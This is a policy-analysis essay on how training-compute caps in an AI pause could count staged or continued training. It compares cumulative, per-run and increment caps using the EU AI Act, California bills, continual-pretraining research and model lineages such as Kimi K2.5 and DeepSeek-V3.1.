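Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 forbids training a model above its threshold. In the EU, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. It can also argue that its model is an exception that does not pose such risks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). It can also impose fines (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

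SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

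These laws are good evidence that legislators can define a cumulative total and that developers can estimate one, but weaker evidence that a regulator could enforce a ban at a precise figure. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent of the reported number, so a provider that reports 9e23 FLOP might have used anything from 6.3e23 to 1.17e24. An error of that size means some unnecessary paperwork or a late notification when a law only triggers extra duties, but under a ban at 1e24 FLOP, the model's legality would depend on it.

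Counting every stage doesn't help if the threshold is too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 1e26 FLOP, according to Kaplan. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, relays a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. Those models appear to fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, even though it counts all of their training. A cap of 1e24 would have forbidden many far less capable models, so the problem is California's threshold, which legislators chose when the best models needed more compute.

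### When a model runs out of headroom

A cumulative total never goes down, and this causes trouble for anyone who maintains a model over many years. The developer in the running example has 1e23 FLOP of headroom left after the first run. Suppose it updates the model every month with 10 billion tokens of recent text. Each update takes

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) = 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP,

so the headroom lasts for 55 updates, or about four and a half years. After that, the developer could not legally correct a factual error or a security flaw through further training.

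Fine-tuning by other people makes the problem larger. Pistillo and Villalobos think counting all of it would be undesirable, partly because developers use fine-tuning to make models follow human preferences. They also think it would be impractical for regulators to track, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models by the end of 2024. They would count fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, whether in one run or several. Under a 1e24 cap, this exemption would let a model trained up to the limit reach 1.15e24. That excess is modest, and a developer could not increase it by splitting the fine-tuning into more runs.

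A developer nearing the cap can also go back to an earlier checkpoint and start a new branch, which needs no exemption. If it returns to the original 9e23 model, it recovers the full 1e23 of headroom, because the new branch doesn't include the later updates. It could then train on the most recent year of text, 120 billion tokens, for 2.16e22 FLOP. The new branch would lack whatever the model had learned from the older updates unless the developer trained on them again. The cap therefore permits maintenance for as long as the developer keeps the old checkpoint, while still serving its purpose of preventing the model from accumulating learning indefinitely.

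Where that is not enough, the cap can rise on a schedule, as Dalrymple proposed for a different reason. Monthly updates in the example use 2.16e22 FLOP a year, so an annual rise of a little over 2 per cent of the original cap would cover them. Regulators are used to revising such figures. The AI Act lets the Commission change its compute threshold without new legislation, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to review the threshold that year.

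However, a rising cap also allows larger new models, while better algorithms are already reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If that compute falls by a factor of three each year, the estimate that MIRI cites, a cap that held capability steady would have to drop from 1e24 to about 3.3e23 FLOP after one year. The model in the example would then be far above the limit. A small annual rise would be much less risky in a pause that also restricts research on algorithms.

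The other possible reply is for regulators to set a reset date and count only the compute used after it. Every existing model would start from zero, so the developer in the example could take its model to 1.9e24 FLOP. If regulators repeated the reset every year, the cumulative cap would become an annual allowance, with no limit on the total. A single reset avoids that, but it gives the greatest advantage to whoever already has the most heavily trained model.

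How much compute a single reset exempts depends on its date. Dalrymple's safe harbour is effectively such a reset, since the saved parameters of a model from before September 2021 seem to qualify as old data. That exemption is fairly small. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, took about 3e23 FLOP to train, less than a third of a 1e24 cap. A reset at the end of 2026 would exempt the training already done on the world's most capable models and let their owners add another 1e24 FLOP to each.

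## The case for limiting what is added to an existing model

An increment cap limits how much compute anyone may add to an existing model, regardless of how much has already gone into it. If the limit is set correctly, the hospital in the earlier example could adapt a downloaded model to its own records, but a developer could not double the same model's training compute.

If the hospital's records come to 100 million tokens, training the 30-billion-parameter model on them once takes 1.8e19 FLOP, about 0.002 per cent of the 9e23 FLOP used in its original training. The developer's second run adds 100 per cent of the original compute. A limit almost anywhere between these two percentages would separate the cases, even without a precise figure for the original compute.

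Pistillo and Villalobos say that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. They also cite research suggesting that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has. But fine-tuning and pre-training use the same basic operations, so an inspector can't distinguish them by looking only at the calculations. They differ in the amount of training, the type of data and the effect on the model. The amount of training is the easiest to measure, and is a reasonable way to distinguish ordinary adaptation from what Pistillo and Villalobos call "disguised model retraining".

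Existing versions of the idea use different thresholds. They specify when a modified model brings new legal duties, or when fine-tuning counts towards a threshold. None was written as a cap, but drafters of a pause could use the same numbers.

### California's fixed amount

California's vetoed SB 1047 set fixed compute thresholds for training and fine-tuning. A "covered model" was one trained with more than 1e26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, fine-tuning a covered model with 3e25 operations or more would have produced a new covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a version of the clause in which the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million.

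The bill also covered smaller changes. A copy fine-tuned with less than 3e25 operations was a "covered model derivative", and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) explains that the bill would have barred anyone from releasing a derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 3e25 threshold determined whether the company doing the fine-tuning had made its own model and so had a developer's duties.

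A fixed amount is simple to apply because a company only has to count its own operations. MIRI's 1e23 limit on post-training is also a fixed amount, but it applies to each run separately. The drawback of a fixed amount is that it allows a proportionally larger change to a model trained with less compute. Adding 3e25 operations is about 30 per cent of the original training for a model that only just qualified as covered, but 3 per cent for a model trained with 1e27 operations, which a developer might use on routine post-training.

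The clause also had no rule for adding up compute across several rounds of fine-tuning. A company could have fine-tuned a covered model twice, with 2.9e25 operations each time, and argued that neither round reached the threshold.

### One third of the original compute

The EU's AI Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission considers that this happens when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the model in the running example, a third is 3e23 FLOP, or about 1.7 trillion tokens.

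The Commission chose a share of the original compute because larger models need more compute to learn from the same data, so a fixed amount would disproportionately affect people who modify large models. Under the formula 6 × N × D, if the modifier trains all the parameters, N is the same before and after, and the added share is the new tokens divided by the original tokens. Two models trained on 5 trillion tokens therefore have the same allowance of 1.7 trillion, even if one has a hundred times as many parameters. But the rule allows more added training for models that have already been trained on more data, so a model trained on 15 trillion tokens has an allowance of 5 trillion.

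Often the modifier won't know the original figure. If it can't reasonably be expected to know and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold:

| Original model | Threshold used | Fallback value |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | 1e25 FLOP | About 3.3e24 FLOP |
| Any other general-purpose model | 1e23 FLOP | About 3.3e22 FLOP |

These values are low because most models in each category used more compute than the minimum. For the 9e23 model, the fallback is a ninth of the true allowance. This gives modifiers a good reason to find out how much compute a model used, or to choose models whose developers publish that figure.

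The one-third rule applies only to "downstream" companies. The original provider can add any amount of compute without creating a new model, because the Commission treats all its later training as part of the same lifecycle. Even fine-tuning that a customer orders through the provider's own service may count as the provider's training, since the Commission considers control of the parameters an important factor.

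This division leaves a gap near the systemic-risk threshold of 1e25. Suppose one company trains a model with 9e24 FLOP and another adds 2.5e24, taking the total over the threshold to 1.15e25. The addition is only 28 per cent of the original compute, so the second company would not normally count as the provider, and the first company didn't make the modified model. It is therefore unclear who would owe the extra duties. The Commission could still decide that the second company does, because the one-third figure is only indicative, but a cap would need a firmer rule about who is responsible.

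The Commission says it expects a modification using this fraction of compute to change a model significantly, but it doesn't derive the fraction from any measurement. In 2025, it acknowledged that few modifications were likely to reach the threshold.

### Where 15 per cent comes from

Pistillo and Villalobos do explain how they derived their lower figure: they would count fine-tuning if it used more than 15 per cent of the original compute. The table shows how large an addition must be to matter under each rule.

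| Original training | SB 1047 | Commission | Pistillo and Villalobos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9e23 | Clause doesn't apply | 3e23 | 1.35e23 |
| Just over 1e26 | 3e25 | 3.3e25 | 1.5e25 |
| 1e27 | 3e25 | 3.3e26 | 1.5e26 |

Their aim is to find the smallest addition that detectably improves a model's loss. They take their data from DeepMind's 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla, which examined how loss falls as training grows. In that data the standard deviation of the loss is about 1 per cent, so they require a fall of about 2 per cent to be 95 per cent certain that an improvement is real. They also assume that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. If compute grows by a factor k, the loss falls by 2 per cent when

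k^(−0.15) = 0.98, so k = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144.

The developer therefore needs 14.4 per cent more compute, which Pistillo and Villalobos round up to 15 to avoid false positives.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies the exponent to the whole loss. Part of the loss is irreducible. Many different words can follow a given stretch of text, so even a perfect model would sometimes predict the wrong one. Scaling laws, including the one in the Chinchilla study, usually represent this as a constant that no amount of training removes. Only the rest of the loss shrinks, and it has to shrink by more than 2 per cent to bring the total down by 2 per cent. If r is the reducible share of the loss, and 0.15 is the exponent for that share, the formula becomes

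k = (1 − 0.02/r)^(−1/0.15).

The values of r below are illustrations, but they show how much the answer depends on this one assumption.

| Reducible share of the loss | Fall needed in that share | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 2 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 4 per cent | 31 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 8 per cent | 74 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 20 per cent | 343 per cent |

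The reducible share of the loss shrinks as models improve, so the best models would need the largest additions of compute. The exponent also assumes that developers enlarge the model and its data together. Fine-tuning normally does not change the number of parameters, so the extra compute is used only to train on more data and probably lowers the loss by less. For both reasons, a detectable general improvement probably takes more than 15 per cent extra compute, and perhaps more than the Commission's third.

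Some evidence also supports a threshold below 15 per cent. Loss is an average over everything a model has to predict, so a developer can greatly improve one ability without changing the average much. Pistillo and Villalobos plot test scores for three families of fine-tuned models, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, whose fine-tuning used less than 10 per cent of the original training compute. Minerva, which Google trained further on mathematical material, improved significantly on difficult quantitative problems. They also mention UL2R, a method that can "drastically improve performance" on some tasks using 0.1 to 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training. A 15 per cent rule would exempt all of this further training.

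Detectability is an odd test of danger. If researchers halved the noise in their measurements, they could detect a 1 per cent fall in loss, and the original formula would give a threshold of 7 per cent for the same models. The 15 per cent threshold is better defended as a practical choice that leaves room for ordinary adaptation, but that defence weakens as post-training grows. If post-training took roughly 20 per cent of the total compute for DeepSeek-R1, as Erben and colleagues estimate, it added 25 per cent to the compute already used. That exceeds the 15 per cent threshold but not the Commission's threshold of one third.

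### The 1.5e25 example

Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate their rule with a model trained using 1.5e25 operations. They say it would be covered by the 1e26 threshold that then applied in the United States, but adding 15 per cent, or 2.25e24, brings the total to only about 1.7e25, roughly a sixth of the threshold. They may have calculated 15 per cent of the threshold instead of the model's own training compute. An addition of just over 15 per cent takes a model past 1e26 only if the model started at about 8.7e25 or more.

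The slip undermines part of their case for enforcement. They argue that regulators would have few companies to watch, because fewer than ten developers appeared to have models above 1.5e25 FLOP. But a model below that level can also cross the threshold if someone adds enough compute, so regulators may have to watch more companies than that.

Their argument about cost is stronger. They estimate that training with 1e26 operations costs about $100 million. At the same price per operation, the smallest counted addition that could push a model over that threshold, about 1.3e25 operations, would cost $13 million, which individuals and small organisations could not afford. Under a pause with a cap of 1e24 operations, the smallest such addition would be 1.3e23 operations and would cost about $130,000. Many small companies and university laboratories could pay that, so a regulator would have far more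 potential violators to watch.

### Eight additions of one third

Any limit expressed as a share needs a baseline, and a great deal depends on whether the baseline moves. Suppose a pause allows additions of up to a third of whatever training the model has already had. The developer in the running example starts at 9e23 FLOP and adds 3e23, for a total of 1.2e24. A third of the new total is 4e23, so the next addition takes the model to 1.6e24. Each step multiplies the total by 4/3, and after eight steps the multiplier is

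(4/3)⁸ ≈ 10.

The model now has about 9e24 FLOP of training, and every addition was legal. The eighth addition alone used 2.2e24 FLOP, two and a half times as much as the original training. A per-run cap would at least hold every run to the same limit, whereas under this rule the allowance grows with the model.

A smaller share only slows the compounding. At 15 per cent, the developer needs 17 additions to multiply the total by ten, and at 10 per cent it needs 25. With a fixed allowance of 3e23 for each addition, it would need 27, and the total would rise linearly.

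The Commission's guidelines don't explain how to treat successive modifications. A company that adds more than a third of the original model's compute becomes the provider of a new model, which would presumably be the "original" for the next company. It is less clear what happens below a third. If three companies in turn each add 30 per cent to the compute of the model they receive, the total reaches 2.2 times the first model's compute, but none of them exceeds a third when measured against the model it received. This would let some companies avoid a provider's duties under the AI Act, and under a pause it would allow a large amount of training that the drafters meant to prevent.

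The solution is to set the baseline at the first model and count all the compute added after it. Developers could then add at most 3e23 FLOP to the model in the example, whether in one run or twenty, for a maximum total of 1.2e24. Pistillo and Villalobos already count fine-tuning "in the aggregate", but their baseline is the compute used to train "the AI model". A drafter would have to specify that this means the first model, or the count could restart with every new version.

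With a fixed baseline, the rule is partly cumulative. Auditors need to know what every company has added since the first model, which brings back much of the record-keeping that an increment cap seemed to avoid. Unlike a cumulative cap, though, the rule gives each model its own ceiling. A model that started at 9e23 can reach 1.2e24, and one that started at 9e25 can reach 1.2e26. For new models under a separate cap of 1e24, the two rules together set a ceiling of about 1.33e24.

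A relative limit also gives developers a reason to overstate the compute in their first model, because a larger baseline means a larger allowance. Under a cumulative cap they gain by understating it, and a fixed allowance doesn't depend on it at all. If a regulator accepted the Commission's 30 per cent margin of error, a developer could report 9e23 FLOP as nearly 1.29e24. An allowance of a third would then be 4.3e23 FLOP, almost half of the true original.

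### Resetting the baseline after a test

AI companies have used accumulated change to decide when to test a model again. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from September 2023, committed the company to tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including during training. Effective compute is roughly the compute a model would have needed to reach the same performance without improvements in training methods, so it rises with better algorithms as well as longer runs. The policy also required tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Google DeepMind originally aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning.

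By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a new comprehensive assessment if a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model to undergo one, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no good way to measure their effect.

A developer can't evade a trigger of this kind by splitting an increase into small steps, because the baseline moves only after a test. If a developer raised the total by a third each time and its methods stayed the same, the fifth increase would bring the total to 4.2 times the baseline and require a new assessment. Under a pause, a developer's allowance could likewise be renewed only after inspectors had tested the model and agreed. Anthropic's policy similarly let the company's Responsible Scaling Officer restrict further training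 of a model just below a danger threshold to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

Such a rule would still let a model grow for as long as it kept passing its tests, so it relies heavily on them. Anthropic's first policy therefore aimed for a safety buffer. Its tests were meant to be sensitive enough to give warning while a model still had a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become a concern. The buffer was larger than the fourfold increase in effective compute allowed between tests, so that no model would become dangerous before its next test. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It had also finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval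 to six months to avoid rushed work.

Both companies have since dropped the multiples. Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and the version that took effect in July calls for a Risk Report every three to six months. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for comparing new checkpoints with the last one that had a full assessment. Staff look for "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance", using benchmark results and facts such as the model's size and provenance.

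Both policies still require a comparison with earlier, assessed models, but the company now decides whether the difference is large enough to matter. That flexibility suits a company reviewing its own models, but it would work much less well in a pause, because inspectors from rival governments would have to agree on what counts as a material increase each time a developer asked for more training.

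## Whether training in stages gives up capability

Under a per-run cap of 1e24 FLOP, the developer in the running example can train its model a second time, and then a third. How much this weakens a pause depends on how much capability the later runs add. The cap still limits capability if a model trained in several stages turns out much worse than one trained in a single run with the same total compute. If the staged model is nearly as good, the cap mostly affects how developers schedule their training. The answer also matters for a cumulative cap, because it counts a FLOP from two years ago the same as one from yesterday.

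### The learning rate

The main technical obstacle to resuming training is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Large steps learn quickly but keep overshooting, so developers reduce the rate towards the end of a run to let the parameters settle. In a common schedule, the rate rises during a short warm-up and then falls along a cosine curve:

rate = min + ½ × (max − min) × (1 + cos(πt/T))

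Here t is the number of steps since the warm-up and T is the planned length of the decline. The developer has to choose T in advance, because the rate should reach its minimum just as the data runs out. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues used a maximum of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a minimum of 3 × 10⁻⁵ in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024).

This is no obstacle for a developer that plans 10 trillion tokens from the start and pauses halfway. With those values, the learning rate at the midpoint is 1.65 × 10⁻⁴, and the second run continues from that rate. The half-trained checkpoint would perform worse than a model that had finished a 5-trillion-token schedule, but the developer may not need to use it. Staging is harder for a developer that wants to release a finished model after the first stage, or that starts from a finished model someone else has released.

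By the end of training, a model's learning rate is very low, so each step changes the model only slightly. If the developer continues training at that rate, the model learns slowly from new data. If the developer raises the rate again, which researchers call rewarming, the larger steps can overwrite what the model already knew.

### Rewarming and replay

Ibrahim and colleagues tested how well developers can balance these two problems. They trained models with 405 million and about 10 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English dataset from 2020, and then on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer dataset drawn from many of the same kinds of sources. In the second stage, they raised the learning rate back to its old maximum and then lowered it along a new cosine curve.

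Some models also received replay, meaning that a share of each batch came from the old data. The researchers removed an equal number of new tokens, so replay did not change the compute. For comparison, they trained other models from scratch on all 600 billion tokens mixed together. These are the losses for the larger model, where lower is better:

| Training | Loss on the Pile | Loss on SlimPajama | Average |
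|---|---|---|---|
| Pile only (300 billion tokens) | 1.75 | 2.24 | 1.99 |
| Pile, then SlimPajama | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| Pile, then SlimPajama with 5 per cent replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| Both mixed in a single run | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

Without replay, the model forgot roughly as much as it learned. With 5 per cent replay, its average loss was within 0.02 of the single run's. The gap was the same for the smaller model. It disappeared when half of that model's second stage was replay, even though the model then saw 150 billion fewer new tokens than the single run.

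A gap of 0.02 is only about 1 per cent of the loss, but doubling the training tokens lowered the loss on the Pile by only 0.03, from 1.75 for the model trained on the Pile alone to 1.72 for the single run. The staged model finished at 1.79 on the Pile, slightly worse than before its second stage, but it beat the single run on the new data. Staging therefore affected overall learning less than the balance between old and new data, which a developer can adjust by changing the amount of replay.

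A bigger change in the data needs more replay. When the researchers moved the smaller model from the Pile to German web text, its loss on the Pile rose from 2.17 to 3.56. With 25 per cent replay it rose only to 2.33, and the average loss across both languages matched that of a model trained on the mixture in a single run. Training the model on SlimPajama one subject area at a time worked poorly, and the researchers recommend mixing subjects within each stage.

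These experiments may slightly overstate how much capability a company would lose by continuing its own model in stages. Between stages, the researchers discarded the optimizer state, the running averages that training software uses to calculate each step. People who download a model often don't have it, but its developer usually does. However, the study used at most about 3.5e22 FLOP to train a model, roughly a thirtieth of a 1e24 cap, so its results may not hold near the cap. Without replay, the larger model forgot a little less than the smaller one, which is mildly encouraging for staging larger models, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

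### Postponing the final decay

Developers can avoid most of the rewarming problem by planning to hold the learning rate constant and lower it only in a short final phase. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024) compares this schedule with the cosine schedule, which lowers the rate throughout the run. When the final phase took 20 per cent of the steps, the best results of the two schedules were almost identical. On a run of 20 billion tokens, a final phase of 5 per cent was enough to nearly match the cosine schedule.

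With this schedule, the developer can save a checkpoint just before the decay and use it twice. One copy goes through the decay to produce a finished model, and the other can resume training at the constant rate whenever the developer gets more data or permission. *IMU-1* (2026), a report on training small language models, mentions this reuse as an advantage of the constant-rate schedule and tests decay phases of 10 to 30 per cent.

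In the running example, suppose the decay covers the last 500 billion of the first 5 trillion tokens and uses 9e22 FLOP. The developer releases the decayed model, then starts its next run from the checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens. The new model lacks only what the first one learned during the decay, and the developer can train on those tokens again. Under a cumulative cap of 1e24 FLOP, the developer also has 1.9e23 FLOP left instead of 1e23, because the decay is not part of the new model's lineage.

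DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has used this method on a large scale. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, it took a DeepSeek-V2 checkpoint from before the decay and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens, with 30 per cent replay. The resulting model was much better at writing code and kept most of its ability with ordinary language.

A company that has only the released version of a model can't do this unless the developer also publishes an earlier checkpoint. A per-run cap therefore restricts companies that continue training their own models less than those that download other developers' models.

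### Diminishing returns after a long first stage

Ibrahim and colleagues studied models with fairly short first stages by today's standards. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, examined what happens as the first stage gets longer. They did more than 450 training runs on models with between 15 million and 1 billion parameters, starting with web text and continuing with computer code or mathematics. This formula fitted their results best:

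L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of tokens in the first and second stages, and L is the loss on the second stage's kind of data. E is the irreducible loss, and A and the α's are positive constants. A longer first stage gives the model a better start, because D₁^(−α₁) gets smaller. But it also brings the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so each token in the second stage lowers the loss less. Liew and Kato call this saturation.

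They tried both remedies described above, replay and starting from a checkpoint before the decay, but saturation persisted. They point to gradients, which the software uses to adjust the parameters, as a possible cause. Gradients were larger in models with longer first stages, which suggests that small changes to such a model have large effects, making it harder to train further.

Saturation makes repeated training less productive, but it doesn't mean that the earlier training was wasted. In the formula, the effect of D₁ on the reducible loss has the exponent

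−α₁ + α₃ log D₂,

so a longer first stage keeps lowering the final loss until log D₂ reaches α₁/α₃. Beyond that point, a model with less earlier training would do better. Liew and Kato looked for this crossover by doubling the size of a 15-million-parameter model and training it on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter. The results were too noisy to show whether it occurred. They also found no crossover when they enlarged a model from 500 million to 1 billion parameters.

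The study does not show how a staged model compares with a single run on the same mixture of web text and code. Returns also diminish within a single run, so some of the decline would occur without a break in training.

A more direct comparison appears in *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The developers trained models on the same total amounts of text and images but introduced the images at different points:

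| Images introduced | Visual knowledge | Reading text in images | Text reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25.8 | 65.7 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| Halfway through | 25.0 | 64.1 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| After 80 per cent of training | 24.2 | 61.5 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

Adding a new kind of data only late in training lowered the model's score by about four points on reading text in images and by less than two points on the other tests shown. A developer that saves a new kind of data for a later stage should expect a similar loss, but a per-run cap doesn't require developers to divide their data that way.

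### From Kimi K2 to Kimi K2.5

Moonshot's own models show how much compute a second stage can add. Kimi K2, from July 2025, is a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. According to *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), Moonshot pre-trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.98 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

For K2.5, Moonshot resumed from a checkpoint near the end of K2's pre-training and trained on 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. It then used about 700 billion tokens to teach the model to handle long documents and videos. Together these phases used 15.7 trillion tokens and 3.01e24 FLOP, slightly more than K2's pre-training. The lineage total is about 6e24 FLOP, but this leaves out post-training, the separate network that processes images, and the extra computation that long documents require, so the true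 total is probably higher.

K2.5 scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier reasoning model based on K2, on all seven tests where the *Kimi K2.5* report compares the two. The score rose from 23.9 to 31.5 per cent on the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic problems, and from 84.5 to 87.6 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. K2.5 also used fewer tokens in its answers on six of the seven tests.

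Moonshot also changed the post-training, so the second stage can't be credited with all of the improvement, and nobody trained a version of K2.5 in a single run for comparison. Based on Moonshot's own experiment, a model that saw images from the start might have been somewhat better. But the company could have trained from scratch and instead used as much compute again on an existing model, which suggests it expected most of the earlier training to carry over.

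Another company has since continued the lineage with the coding model Composer 2. Its developers continued K2.5's pre-training on a large dataset, mostly of code, and then used reinforcement learning (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). They also gave a smaller model three different amounts of continued pre-training and found that the gains carried over into its performance after reinforcement learning, so a second stage of training can improve the results of a later one.

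### From DeepSeek-V3 to V3.1

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and the usual figure for its pre-training is 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.29e24 FLOP. DeepSeek, in its model card for V3.1, describes a much smaller second stage than Moonshot's. It took the V3 base checkpoint and trained it on 630 billion tokens with documents of up to 32,000 tokens, then on 209 billion with documents of up to 128,000:

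6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (839 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.86 × 10²³ FLOP.

This is about 6 per cent of the original pre-training. DeepSeek then carried out new post-training, which the estimate leaves out.

Without extended reasoning, V3.1 scores 74.9 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 68.4 for the March 2025 version of V3. Its score rose from 45.4 to 66.0 on a test of repairing real software, and fell slightly, from 51.3 to 49.8, on one mathematics competition. The second stage's contribution is even less clear than for K2.5, since the new post-training could account for most of the changes.

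Both first stages used about three times as much compute as a 1e24 cap allows. To see how the rules differ, suppose the cap were 4e24 FLOP and the increment cap were a third of a model's earlier training:

| | Kimi K2 to K2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 to V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest stage | 3.01e24 | 3.29e24 |
| Lineage total | 5.99e24 | 3.47e24 |
| Per-run cap of 4e24 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Cumulative cap of 4e24 | Second stage forbidden | Allowed |
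| Increment cap of one third | Second stage forbidden | Allowed |

The DeepSeek results don't depend on the exact size of V3's first stage. The increment cap would allow the second stage as long as V3 had trained on at least 2.5 trillion tokens. For Kimi, the cumulative and increment caps happen to be almost equally strict, since each would leave room for a little over 5 trillion of the 15.7 trillion new tokens. (MIRI's post-training limit of 1e23 is stricter than any of these. It would forbid even the first part of DeepSeek's second stage, which took 1.4e23.)

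With a per-run cap of 1e24 FLOP and no separate limit on post-training, Moonshot could have trained K2.5 in six runs of about 5 trillion tokens each. If it had kept the same data and learning-rate schedule and saved its full checkpoints, the model would have been practically identical.

### Why reuse seemed to bring little benefit

In 2023 there was a good argument that none of this would matter much. Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023), by Matthew Barnett, compares a model's real compute with its adjusted compute, the amount that a single run from scratch would need to reach the same performance. In its simplest version, each new model gets the full benefit of its own run, C, and keeps a fraction α of the adjusted compute of the model before it:

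Aₙ = Cₙ + α × Aₙ₋₁

If the compute used in each run grows by a factor r every year, then after many years the ratio of adjusted to real compute approaches

A/C = r/(r − α).

When Barnett wrote, the compute used to train the largest models was growing by a factor of 4.2 a year. Even if nothing were lost between runs (α equals 1), reuse would give a developer only about 1.3 times the compute of its latest run, because the older runs are so much smaller. Barnett concluded that reuse would probably raise AI capabilities only modestly.

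A per-run cap removes the growth on which this conclusion depends. Once every developer has reached the cap, r equals 1 and the ratio approaches 1/(1 − α), which is 2 if half the earlier learning survives each new run and 10 if 90 per cent survives. If all of it survives, the ratio rises by one with every run. In Epoch AI's table, the benefit of reuse rises from 1.3 to 4.1 times when compute growth slows to 1.3 times a year, roughly the rate at which hardware improves. Under Barnett's formula, developers will therefore gain most from staged training in the conditions a pause would create.

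Barnett's other argument survives better. When a developer reuses an old model's parameters, it also keeps the old architecture, which may learn more slowly than a newer one. The version of his model that covers this case is

Aₙ = β × Pₙ × Cₙ + Aₙ₋₁,

where P measures algorithmic progress and β is the share of it that an old model can use. Suppose a developer does one run a year at the cap. The table shows the result after five runs, in units of one run with first-year methods. The growth factor of three is the estimate that MIRI cites.

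| Algorithmic progress | β | Five runs on one model | One new run from scratch in year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Threefold each year | 1 | 121 | 81 |
| Threefold each year | 0.5 | 61 | 81 |

If algorithms improve quickly, training a new model from scratch is nearly as good as training an old one in five stages, or better if the old architecture can't make full use of the new methods. If they don't improve, five stages give a developer the equivalent of five times the per-run cap. MIRI's proposed restrictions on algorithm research would reduce what developers can achieve either way, but would also make repeatedly training an old model far more attractive than starting again. A rule on cumulative compute is therefore more necessary in a pause that restricts research than in one that doesn't.

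Moonshot's next model fits this pattern. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a new architecture and training methods that are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. With that gain, a new run of 2.4e24 FLOP would produce about as capable a model as the 6e24 FLOP that went into K2.5 with K2's methods. After a year of such progress, a developer could match K2.5 in a single run smaller than either of its two training stages.

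### OpenAI Five and its rerun

In an older example from reinforcement learning, a lineage's total compute was a poor guide to capability. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five compete. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (OpenAI, 2019) describes training it for ten months on thousands of chips. In April 2019 it became the first AI to beat the reigning world champions in an esport.

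The developers didn't want to restart training each time they improved the system or the game changed. Instead, about once every two weeks, or around twenty times over the ten months, they performed what they called surgery, altering the system while keeping as much of its learning as possible. If each change counted as a new training run, a per-run cap would have let OpenAI use roughly twenty times the limit in total.

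OpenAI later trained a second system from scratch with the final design, and it reportedly became stronger than the original with a fraction of the compute. Much of the original's training had gone into earlier versions, so the lineage total greatly overstated the compute needed for the final result. A cumulative cap would have treated the weaker system as the more dangerous one.

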